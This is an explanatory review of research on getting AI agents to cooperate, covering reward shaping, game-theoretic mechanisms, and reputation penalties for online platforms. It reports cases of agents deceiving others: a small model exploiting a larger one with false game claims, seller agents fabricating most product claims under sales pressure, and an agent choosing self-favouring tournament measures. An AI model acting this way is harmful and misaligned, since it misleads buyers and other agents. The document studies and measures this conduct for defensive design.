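What the models learned carried over imperfectly to four other games. The utilitarian model cooperated nearly every time, even in a game where both sides would have gained more if it had defected. It seems to have learned to cooperate rather than to raise the total payoff. It handled new names for the two actions, but its behaviour changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the old names, so part of what it had learned was evidently to prefer a particular word.

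The deontological reward is easier to apply outside a game because it requires only remembering the other side's last move, while the utilitarian reward requires knowing what the other side gained. But someone still has to decide what counts as cooperating, which is harder in an argument about a pull request than in a game with two possible moves.

Other groups have tried related methods. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), researchers calculated the best choices for a selfish agent and for a moral one in a prisoner's dilemma where players take turns, then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate them. *MoralReason* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to written moral dilemmas instead of games. After training on deontology, which judges actions by rules, a model's score for applying it to unfamiliar dilemmas rose from about 0.21 to 0.66. Training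 also worked for utilitarianism, which judges actions by their results, but virtue ethics, which starts from good character, was harder to teach.

### Combining several principles

A developer who doesn't want to choose one moral theory can combine several. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025), in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*, do this with a method called PriENE. After each action, the agent checks how the well-being of everyone in the group has changed, using three measures:

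- the utilitarian measure is the sum of everyone's well-being
- the maximin measure is the well-being of the worst-off agent
- the egalitarian measure adds up how far each agent is from the average

Each principle *p* produces a signal f_p that depends on whether its measure improved, worsened or stayed the same. The agent averages the signals and adds the result to its ordinary reward:

r′ = r + (f₁ + f₂ + f₃) / 3

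Woodgate and Ajmeri tested this in a simulated world where each agent can collect berries of only one colour, and some colours are scarcer than others. Agents can eat berries or throw them to other agents, and an episode ends after 200 steps or when every agent has died.

| Agents' reward | Inequality (lower is better) | Fewest berries | Total berries | Steps lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own berries only | 0.43 | 2.06 | 69.12 | 95.08 |
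| Utilitarian | 0.48 | 1.96 | 77.14 | 100.55 |
| Maximin | 0.42 | 2.09 | 79.51 | 106.20 |
| Egalitarian | 0.38 | 3.23 | 65.82 | 94.83 |
| PriENE | 0.37 | 2.81 | 78.64 | 106.85 |

PriENE beats each principle on that principle's own measure, but egalitarian agents left the poorest with more than PriENE did, and maximin agents collected more in total. PriENE's lead over egalitarian agents on inequality is only 0.01, and the published averages have no margins of error.

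The table also shows that a reward doesn't guarantee the outcome it is named for. Utilitarian agents aimed for the highest total but came third. Averaging the principles still requires a moral judgement, namely that each should get a third of the weight. Woodgate and Ajmeri mention an alternative in which any one principle could make the whole signal negative, which would produce a more cautious agent.

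### Rewards for attention and support

A reward can also sound pro-social without being so. In *Learning to Make Friends*, Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu (2025) simulated a social network in which 30 GPT-4o mini agents discussed climate change. To reproduce how people behave online, they based the agents' five rewards on what motivates human users. The agents saw their scores and adjusted their plans, sometimes with tips from a "coach" model. The underlying model did not change, so in that respect the scores were closer to a platform's incentives than to training.

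In the table, *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer can set separately for each reward.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Social interaction | (1 − w) × messages and comments sent ÷ actions allowed + w × messages and comments received ÷ all those on the network |
| Information seeking | (1 − w) × new topics seen ÷ all topics + w × variety of topics seen |
| Self-presentation | (1 − w) × share of own actions that are posts + w × score for likes minus dislikes |
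| Coordination | (1 − w) × mentions of the agent ÷ all posts and comments + w × share of last round's private messagers it answered |
| Emotional support | average of (sentiment + 1) ÷ 2 over messages and comments received |

An agent's overall reward is a weighted average of the five. Sentiment runs from −1 for a hostile message to 1 for a supportive one.

The emotional support reward measures the support an agent receives rather than the support it gives. An agent that comforts ten others and gets no reply scores 0, while a rude agent with loyal admirers could score close to 1. An agent also scores lower when it is ignored than when it receives a mildly hostile reply. A single reply with a sentiment of −0.5 gives a reward of 0.25, so an agent would gain by provoking someone who would otherwise ignore it.

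The self-presentation reward has a similar flaw. If its two parts have equal weight, an agent that spends every action on posts that all 29 others dislike scores about 0.56, while one that posts nothing scores 0.25. Although it counts an empty reply as much as a useful one, the coordination reward comes closest to the working definition of pro-social behaviour, because answering a message uses up one of the agent's three actions per round and may help the sender.

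These rewards suit the simulation, which was meant to capture what people want from social media, but they would be flawed if a platform adopted them to encourage kindness. Rewarding the sender of a supportive message, rather than the recipient, would correct the emotional support reward, though it would also reward flattery.

Coaching helped only modestly overall in the experiment. Emotional support scores were fairly high because most of the agents were friendly anyway. Social interaction and coordination were harder to improve because they depend on what others do.

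### When the other side is selfish

An agent that has learned to care about others is easily exploited by one that hasn't. Piche and colleagues paired differently trained agents in Trust-and-Split, and the table shows each agent's average points per round. The "conditional" agents were trained with a method called Advantage Alignment.

| Pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Group reward and group reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
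| Selfish and selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Group reward and selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Conditional and conditional | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Conditional and selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Conditional and group reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

The cooperative agent's points fell from 49.9 to 17.5 when it met a selfish one, and it would have scored more by being selfish itself. The selfish agent scored only 0.7 points more than it would have by cooperating, so most of the cooperative agent's loss benefited no one. Owners have good reason to replace an agent that does this badly, which would add to the drift towards selfish models that Tewolde and colleagues simulated.

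The small Qwen model also learned to exploit larger models. Piche and colleagues trained it against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 17 times its size, which they ran with little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take advantage of the larger one. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 Nano had a similar result.

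The best reply so far is to train agents that cooperate only with those who cooperate. Advantage Alignment changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turned out than the average outcome from the same position. Ordinary training uses only the agent's own advantage, G_A. Advantage Alignment uses:

G_A + k·P_A·G_B

G_B is agent B's advantage, P_A is the sum of agent A's earlier advantages with recent ones counting more, and k sets the strength of the extra term. Training reinforces actions that help B when things have gone well for A (P_A is positive) and actions that hurt B when they have gone badly (P_A is negative). A therefore learns something close to tit-for-tat without anyone writing that rule.

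Against a conditional agent, a selfish agent gets fewer points (30.0) than an agent that always cooperates (37.1) or another conditional agent (41.6). When Piche and colleagues trained a new selfish learner against a fixed conditional agent, it learned to cooperate. Simply prompting a model to reciprocate worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the richer games.

However, conditional agents get lower rewards when they play each other than unconditional cooperators do, and they partly exploit those cooperators. The method is also unreliable. Two of eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down into malformed text. The agent needs access to the other agents' rewards during training, but not afterwards. All the games had two players, so they didn't test whether such agents could tell whom to punish in a larger group.

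### Agents that the platform doesn't own

A platform usually can't retrain the agents that visit it, because it doesn't control their models or their instructions. But some of these ideas work without retraining. For example, a marketplace that settles payments itself could enforce reward transfer by passing part of each agent's earnings to its trading partner. That would help only if the agents, or the owners who choose them, respond to earnings.

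A platform can also add its own agents. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) models 100 individuals who repeatedly choose whether to give up some of their own payoff to help someone else. These individuals represent people and tend to copy strategies that have higher payoffs. Some help only those they consider good, but each forms its own opinion of the others, so refusing to help a defector can look selfish to everybody else. Cooperation collapses under most of the model's moral rules.

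Pires and Santos then had each individual meet an artificial agent in a share of their encounters. The agent helped only those it considered good. Under two of the four moral rules they tested, a small share was enough to raise cooperation substantially. Under the other two, cooperation stayed low until the share passed a higher threshold, then became almost universal. The agent made helping more beneficial than refusing, and made it easier to tell cooperators from defectors.

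No people or language models took part, so this is evidence that the idea is coherent, but not that it works. The individuals resemble owners who switch to whichever agent earns the most, but real owners may switch more slowly or for other reasons. The share also refers to encounters rather than accounts, so on a busy platform even a small share could mean a very large number of encounters, and the platform would bear the cost each time its agent helped.

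The artificial agent had to be selective about whom it helped. When Pires and Santos made it help everyone, cooperation among the others decreased under the two rules where a small share of selective help had worked. Cooperation mostly stayed at zero under the other two rules.

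## Can rules of interaction make self-interested agents cooperate?

A platform that can't retrain the AI agents that use it can still change the rules for how they interact. Game theorists call such a rule a mechanism. A mechanism changes the consequences of each action but not the agents' goals, so a self-interested agent may cooperate because cooperating now earns it more points.

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval mainly to compare four mechanisms: repeated meetings, visible histories, mediators and contracts. They required each mechanism to leave agents free to do anything they could do before and to add no points from outside, which excludes platform subsidies. Talk alone doesn't qualify, because two agents who promise each other to check their claims would each still gain 1 point by breaking the promise.

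### Meeting again

Suppose the two agents in the forum example meet repeatedly, with probability δ of another round after each one. Each agent could use the "grim trigger" strategy, checking every claim until the other agent skips a check, then never checking again.

If both do this, each gets 2 per round. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so each expects 2/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that skips now gets 3 once and 1 in every later round. Checking is at least as good when:

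2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to δ ≥ ½. CoopEval set δ at 0.8, which makes steady checking worth 10 in expectation and skipping worth 7.

The agents must not know which round is the last. If they did, both would skip in that round, because nothing follows it. Neither would then have anything to lose by skipping in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

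The threshold is also ½ in the three-player common pool, where an agent that holds back gains 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 per round after the others stop contributing. With a thousand players it is about ⅔, which still looks easy to meet, but it relies on the threat that the other 999 agents will stop contributing if one does. A single faulty agent could therefore end cooperation for everyone.

### Meeting strangers who have a record

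On a large platform, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. Under CoopEval's reputation mechanism, agents get a random new partner each round and see what that partner did recently. An agent that skips a check risks doing worse with later partners who see its record.

A record of an agent's past actions can be ambiguous. If B skipped a check last round, it may have cheated an honest partner or punished one that had cheated somebody else. If other agents treat both cases alike, punishing a cheat damages the punisher's own record, so a self-interested agent has less reason to punish. Tewolde and colleagues therefore tested two versions of the record. One shows only the partner's recent rounds. The other also shows what the partner's earlier partners had done, and their partners in turn, so an agent can work out who cheated first.

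### Delegating the choice

A mediator is a third party, here a simple program, that acts for any agent that asks it to. Its plan is public. For the forum game, a good plan is to check the claims if both agents delegate and skip the check if only one does. The table shows what agent A gets.

| | B checks | B skips | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A checks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A skips | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A delegates | 3 | 1 | 2 |

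A does at least as well by delegating as by choosing for itself, whatever B does, and strictly better if B also delegates. The mediator never exposes A to exploitation because it checks A's claims only when it is also checking B's.

This works because of the plan for a lone delegator. If the mediator checked claims for anyone who delegated, A could collect 3 by skipping its own check while B delegated, and the original temptation would return.

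### Signing a contract

A contract makes payments between the agents depend on their actions, and it takes effect only if everyone signs. For example, a contract might require an agent that skips a check to pay the other agent 1.5.

| What the agents do | Agent A gets | Agent B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both check | 2 | 2 |
| Only A checks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Only B checks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Neither checks | 1 | 1 |

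If the other agent checks, an agent now gets 2 for checking and 1.5 for not checking. If the other agent doesn't check, it gets 1.5 for checking and 1 for not checking. A payment of 1 would make an agent indifferent, and any larger payment makes checking the better choice whatever the other agent does. A charge imposed by the platform would have to be just as large, but under the contract the money goes to the agent that suffered the loss, so the agents' combined payoff doesn't change. Signing is also worthwhile, because each agent can expect 2 with the contract and 1 without it.

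In theory, contracts scale fairly well to larger groups. In the three-player pool, an agent that holds back must pay the others at least 0.5 in total, and with a thousand players this rises only to 0.9985. But all thousand have to sign, so one agent that refuses, or never reads the offer, can block the contract.

### What the theory guarantees

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four mechanisms. Suppose a one-off game has an equilibrium, such as mutual skipping, but another combination of actions would give every player strictly more. Selfish players can then reach those better payoffs in equilibrium if they have a mediator or contracts. Repetition and the fuller version of reputation also make this possible if another round is likely enough.

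The equilibrium in the theorem is "subgame perfect", which means that an agent would want to carry out each threat if the occasion arose. When agents see only their partner's own record, the proof gives a weaker result, in which some threats might be bluffs. Only the weaker result applies to the repetition and reputation experiments, because agents there saw just the last three rounds.

Universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism. If B ignores the mediator and skips, A gains nothing by delegating. If B rejects the contract, A's signature has no effect. If B skips every round whatever A does, A should skip too. So the theorem shows that selfish agents can sustain cooperation, but we can't use it to predict whether they will.

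### What the models did

CoopEval tested six AI agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues ran every match-up three times, except in the reputation setting, where partners kept changing. In total, the models made more than 50,000 decisions.

The contestants played the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player common pool and two other games:

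- In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, whose business quadruples it. The other decides whether to share the returns.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns its own price plus 2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus 2. Undercutting by 1 always pays until both reach 2.

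For mediators and contracts, each agent first proposed a design. The agents then voted for all the designs they approved of, and the game used the one with the most votes.

The table puts the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Common pool | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
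| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with partners' histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, own history only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The averages combine games with very different results. Repetition did almost as well as contracts in the prisoner's dilemma and better in the trust game. But in the common pool, the game most like a shared platform, repetition achieved only a third of the possible gain, while contracts achieved 88%. Even the common pool had only three players, and CoopEval didn't test larger groups.

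A high score isn't always good news either, because the cooperative outcome of the traveller's dilemma is collusion between two sellers.

Contracts and mediators did well, although the agents had to design them. In the common pool, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the other agents did. The game used only one design, so one competent designer in a group was often enough. Mediation did less well, mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

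The average payoff can be high even when one agent does badly. In the common pool with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have kept if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 it would have earned under full cooperation. The margin of error on Claude's figure is wide (0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

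Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and giving agents more history made it even less effective. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They also expressed uncertainty about other agents' intentions in 58% of their written reasoning, far more than under any other mechanism.

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that contracts are easier to act on because they spell out how the payoffs have changed, whereas agents have to interpret a history of interactions. Its author, Tewolde, also cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism. CoopEval's reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on what counts as bad conduct, and a system that let them agree might rank higher.

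### Which agents survive

A mechanism also has to work once owners have drifted towards the models that earn most. Tewolde and colleagues simulated that drift with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary biology. Each model starts with an equal share of the population, and its share then changes by this rule:

new share of model i = x_i·e^(0.1·f_i) / Σ_j x_j·e^(0.1·f_j)

Here x_i is the model's current share of the population and f_i is its average payoff against the current population. The denominator sums over all the models so that the shares add up to 1. If two models each have half the population and their payoffs are 2 and 1, the model with the higher payoff grows to 52.5% of the population in one step. Its share would pass 99% within 50 steps if the payoff gap stayed the same. However, the payoffs change as the population does, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps.

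| Mechanism | Average at the start | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With any of these three mechanisms, selection favoured models that cooperated reliably, and GPT-4o and Qwen generally declined. In one common-pool run with contracts, Qwen had the second-best payoff at the start and the second-worst at the end, after the mix of opponents had changed. The selection method can't be applied to reputation because each agent faces a changing set of partners, so it is unknown whether selection would have made reputation work.

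This is the most encouraging result in CoopEval, because it suggests that competition between owners could strengthen cooperation once suitable rules are in place. But selection acted on only six agents, none built to exploit the rules. The starting mix of agents also matters, because in a population where every agent always defects, a newcomer that begins by cooperating earns less than the rest and disappears.

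### Newer models and a fifth mechanism

Newer versions have replaced the models CoopEval tested, and nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison. The closest follow-up, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with no mechanism, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

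That result depends on the set-up. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) put groups of identical agents in a game where each could contribute up to 20 tokens. With no manager and no communication, Claude agents cooperated 100% of the time, Gemini 96%, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. Claude's agents contributed 10 tokens on average, so "cooperating" didn't mean giving everything. Still, some models tend to cooperate in ways that don't show in a one-off game with instructions to maximise points.

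Kundu and colleagues went on to test a fifth mechanism, in which agents learn how similar their decisions tend to be. Suppose both agents plan to check their claims, and A considers skipping instead. If A believes there is a probability *b* that B will make the same switch, A expects 1 with probability *b* and 3 otherwise. Checking is at least as good when:

2 ≥ b + 3(1 − b)

This gives b ≥ ½, the same threshold as for repetition. The reasoning is controversial because A's choice doesn't cause B's, so some decision theorists hold that A should ignore the correlation. Consistent with that view, GPT-5.4 mini defected even when told that the other agent was 100% similar. Six of the nine models moved from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at between 60% and 80%.

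The weakness of similarity scores is that even meaningless ones can lead models to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues told five models that their scores came from coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly disregarded the scores, and even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. On a real platform, a dishonest agent could invent a high score to win trust.

When the scores came from real tests of moral reasoning or personality, agents achieved about 72% of the possible gain. Kundu and colleagues rank similarity second among the mechanisms, just above mediation, but they seem to compare a score from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mediation scored 0.83 and repetition 0.77, so similarity would come fourth.

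### A platform that learned its own rule

A platform could train a program to find a mechanism instead of choosing one from theory. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues did this at Google DeepMind with human players in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), before language-model agents were common.

Four players drew on a shared pool of 200 units. In each round, a "social planner" divided resources from the pool among them. Each player kept some of its allocation as profit and returned the rest, which grew by 40% before re-entering the pool. The pool could never exceed 200 units, and the game ended if it was empty.

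The researchers first tried simple rules of this form:

allocation to player i = w·R/4 + (1 − w)·R·c_i/C

R is the size of the pool, c_i is what player i returned in the last round, and C is the total all four returned. When w is 1, everyone gets an equal share whatever they did. Players free-rode, and only 5% of games ended with all four still active. When w is 0, each player's share is proportional to what they returned. Players who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and were shut out permanently. Under that rule, 60% of games reached the end with at least one player still active, but none did with all four.

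Koster and colleagues then trained neural networks to imitate human players, and used reinforcement learning to train a planner on these simulated players. The planner's reward was the total profit players took home. With new human players, the planner produced about 150% more profit than the best simple rule, and divided the profit more equally than the proportional rule.

The planner typically cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer to bring them back. It was also stricter when the pool was low. The researchers imitated this with a formula that anyone can read:

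w = (R/200)²²

With 150 units in the pool, w is about 0.002, so allocations depend almost entirely on what players returned. With 190 units, w is 0.32, and about a third of the allocation is split equally. In the next experiment, this formula did about as well as the planner. A retrained planner later produced more total profit, but players found the formula fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

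A platform could try the same approach with anything scarce that it controls, such as computing time, visibility or reviewers' attention. Briefly excluding participants and then giving them a fresh start seems sensible. But the planner worked because its simulated players closely matched real people. A platform for agents would have to rebuild its simulation as owners switched models. It would also need to know how much each participant had put back, which the game recorded exactly.

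### From game moves to posts and comments

All these games had a short list of actions, and the software could score each one. Neither is true of a forum. As Hao and colleagues point out, a language agent's possible actions include any text it could write. The platform can detect that an agent posted a comment but not whether the agent checked it first. If the comment saves one reader an hour and misleads another, nobody records either effect.

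Contracts are the most vulnerable to this problem because they need a test for whether someone has broken them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts written in code with contracts written in ordinary language. Two agents crossed a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One began with red chips and the other with blue, so on some boards neither could finish alone. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later steps, but without a contract they failed to keep 32% of these promises.

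On boards where each agent needed the other, both finished in 61% of games without a contract. With contracts that the software enforced as code, the figure rose to 79%. With ordinary-language contracts, which another model interpreted at each turn, it fell to 46%. The interpreting model was highly accurate, but the agents seemed to rely too much on the agreement and stopped making the extra trades they still needed. The agents were six older or smaller models, and most played each board only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

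Software can enforce a contract about posts only when it can check the relevant fact, such as whether a proposed code change passes its tests or a quotation appears in the source. A judge has to decide whether a comment is fair or useful. If the judge misses most violations, the payment has to be much larger, as with the platform's charge for unchecked claims.

Mediation carries over best to exchanges that the platform can complete itself. In a marketplace, the platform can hold one agent's payment and the other's goods, then release both or neither. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) found mediation the most effective of the mechanisms it tested in a simulated market, with 29% higher total payoffs than communication alone. In a harder test than any in CoopEval, the researchers then refined prompts for hostile agents to find the most damaging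 attack. The worst attack combined bait offers with messages meant to create distrust. It lowered payoffs by 13.3%, and the market recovered after each disruption.

A forum could use a similar rule for some exchanges. If two agents agree to review each other's work, the platform could wait until it has both reviews before publishing either. That would stop an agent from taking a review and giving nothing back, but it wouldn't stop both from sending worthless reviews.

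Repetition requires the least from the platform because each agent judges its partner's conduct itself, so it can work even when no one else could judge a comment's value. But the agents have to meet again, recognise each other and remember what happened, which for many agents means keeping notes. A platform with a hundred thousand accounts could help by sorting agents into small, lasting groups. CoopEval's weak result for repetition in the common pool suggests that exchanges between pairs would benefit more from repetition than group projects would.

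Agents sometimes fail to cooperate for reasons other than selfishness. Some want to help but don't know how, and a contract is of little use to them. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight leading models in teams where agents lost nothing by helping a colleague and the instructions asked for cooperation. Some models still failed to help. Explicit procedures roughly doubled the performance of models that weren't competent at working together, while small rewards for sharing helped those that could share but didn't.

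Evidence from open-ended settings is only starting to appear. The Concordia contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, uses scenarios in ordinary language but compares agents rather than rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which notes that most earlier studies relied on simple games or markets, used a simulated world where agents had 39 tools and could act over several game days. It also recounts an Anthropic experiment in which competing agents settled a dispute by holding a performance tournament. The losers stood down as agreed, but the winner had chosen performance measures that favoured itself.

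## Can reputation keep agents honest when the platform cannot check the truth?

Reputation was the weakest mechanism in CoopEval, where each agent had to interpret its partner's record itself. A platform can do some of this interpretation by turning each action into a label or score that every agent can read. This approach relies on indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those who have helped others.

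Suppose agents take turns giving and receiving help, with a new partner each time. Helping has a cost of *c* and gives the recipient a benefit of *b*. An agent that refuses gets a bad label, and nobody helps it again. Refusing therefore saves *c* now but loses *b* in the next round. If γ is the weight an agent puts on the next round, helping is worthwhile when:

γ·b ≥ c

In the forum example, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so γ must be at least ½, the same threshold as for repeated meetings with one partner. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that this condition makes cooperation a possible equilibrium if everyone can see each action or read a public report of it. If only the two agents involved know what happened, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to cooperate.

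### Who deserves a good label?

The argument above depends on labels rewarding the right conduct. Norms differ mainly on how an agent should treat a known cheat. The table shows the label an agent gets for each action.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
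| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Under stern judging, an agent must help good agents and refuse bad ones to keep its good label. Helping a cheat counts as misconduct.

In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) compared these four norms, plus one that labels everybody bad, in a simulation with 500 agents. The agents were Q-learners, programs that keep a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. They met at random for single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, and each could see its own label and its opponent's. Only stern judging and simple standing produced cooperation. Under the other norms, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

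A likely reason is that image scoring and shunning both give an agent a bad label for refusing to cooperate with a cheat. The simpler records in CoopEval had the same weakness.

Cooperation spread suddenly once enough agents had learned to treat good and bad partners differently, and stern judging needed fewer such agents than simple standing did. Whether the population reached that point also depended on how the agents learned. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which labels alone failed to make simple learners cooperate. Labels did work when the researchers changed the learners' rewards or added agents that always followed the norm, much like the selective helpers in Pires and Santos's model.

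Language models may be able to develop their own norm. Zhu and colleagues told agents to look after their own long-term interests and let the recipient in each encounter post a public comment, in one of five tones, about the other agent's conduct. Without comments, none of the four reasoning models ever helped. With comments, DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode always helped, and the other three helped 69% to 98% of the time. Most models also did better than a pair of attackers who praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else.

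The words in the comments seemed to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents were told which number meant good, and several models did worse even then. This supports Tewolde's suggestion that reputation might work better if agents could agree on what counts as bad conduct. But each agent had only about four chances to help, and the recipient always knew whether it had received help, whereas a customer often can't tell whether an agent's claims are true.

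### A penalty based on complaints

Suppose a seller's agent describes a jacket as waterproof. The platform has never tested the jacket, and its only record of the jacket's features comes from the seller. It can see complaints, but some misled buyers never complain and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, by Yang and colleagues, designs a penalty for this situation. Their model of a seller's complaint rate is:

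D = p·H + q·(1 − H) + random noise

H is the harm done, roughly the share of buyers the seller misled. The platform sees only the complaint rate, D, which depends on H, the chance that a misled buyer complains (*p*), and the chance that a satisfied buyer complains (*q*). If *p* is 60% and *q* is 5%, an honest seller has a complaint rate of about 5%, while one that misleads 13% of its buyers has a rate of about 12%.

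After each round, the platform updates the seller's reputation *r*, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears to the seller as a rating of up to five stars:

new r = r + ρ·(1 − r) − P

Here ρ is the rate at which a reputation recovers by itself, and P is the penalty. Buyers are less likely to choose a seller with a low reputation, so a penalty reduces the seller's future sales.

The simplest penalty is proportional to complaints, P = c·D, where *c* sets its strength. This has two faults. It punishes honest sellers for mistaken complaints, and it is too lenient on trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinise their claims less and so report fewer of their lies. Yang and colleagues instead propose:

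P = c·(1 + λr)·max(0, D − τ)

The platform protects honest sellers by ignoring complaints up to a rate τ, the allowance. The term 1 + λr gives each complaint above the allowance more weight when the seller has a high reputation, to make up for the lies that buyers don't report.

This example shows the effect of each part. Suppose the recovery rate is 0.25, *c* is 1, and each seller's complaint rate stays fixed. A reputation settles when each round's recovery equals the penalty. Under the flat penalty, it settles at r = 1 − D/0.25. The other columns use τ = 0.075 and λ = 3.6, which Yang and colleagues derived for their simulated market.

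| Seller | Complaint rate | Flat penalty | Allowance only | Allowance and λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fabricates claims | 12% | 0.52 | 0.82 | about 0.50 |

With the flat penalty, the honest seller loses a full star for mistakes it didn't make. The allowance fixes this but also lets the dishonest seller recover to 0.82. Adding λ brings the dishonest seller back down to about 0.50 without affecting the honest one.

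A platform can estimate the allowance from its own data. If most sellers are nearly honest, the lower end of their complaint rates shows how often satisfied buyers complain, and the platform can add a margin to that. It can't estimate λ the same way, because it never learns which buyers were misled. A λ of 3.6 assumes that misled buyers are 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation as about one with the highest. The method therefore needs an assumption about how trust affects complaints, although it needs no facts about individual products. Yang and colleagues leave estimating λ from audits to future work.

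### Did the penalty make sellers honest?

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty in simulated markets built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Thirty sellers each had an agent that saw rivals' listings and some of a product's true features, then wrote its own listing. A claim counted as fabricated if nothing in the product's full record supported it. The agents ran on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash.

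Telling the agents to be honest did not prevent most of the fabrication. When they were under pressure to win sales and had no honesty instruction, 82% to 99% of the claims they added were false. With one of six differently worded honesty instructions, 43% to 93% were false. The most effective wording warned of complaints and a fall in reputation, but it made a large difference only for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini.

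The test was severe because other parts of the agents' instructions conflicted with honesty. One version made beating competitors the agent's only objective, and another included the instruction "Ignore generic disclaimers". The results are most relevant to owners who ask for honesty but clearly care more about sales.

Honest sellers kept 100% of their sales under the new penalty, but 89% when Yang and colleagues removed its allowance. They kept 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three established reputation methods. The 100% result is partly due to the simulation's setup, which put the allowance above the rate of mistaken complaints. The new penalty also had the best overall result, counting both misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales, with all four models. The penalty can protect buyers even from an agent that keeps lying, because fewer people buy from a seller with a low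 rating.

However, the penalty alone barely changed what the agents wrote. They became much more honest only when they also received a short note after their rating fell. The note said that their reputation and sales had dropped and told them to reverse whatever they had changed in their last listing. It didn't mention honesty or name a particular claim.

The note might have worked simply by making the agent stop and think, so Yang and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment:

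| Version | Penalty for complaints | Note to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | none |
| B | no | a generic note about how it prepares listings |
| C | yes | the same generic note |
| D | yes | a note about its fall in reputation and sales |

The generic notes in B and C were about as long as the note in D and arrived in the same rounds. Fabrication in B was within 4 percentage points of A, so a prompt to reflect had almost no effect. Adding the penalty in C also made little difference. In D, when the note also reminded agents of the lesson in later rounds, fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in B for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones. Without that reminder, agents often started fabricating again once their rating had recovered.

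Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, since the agents lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. But no version gave agents the note about falling sales without the penalty, so the agents in D may have been protecting their sales or obeying an instruction to undo their last change. The experiment shows that the penalty and the note work in combination, but not how much of the effect depends on a real loss.

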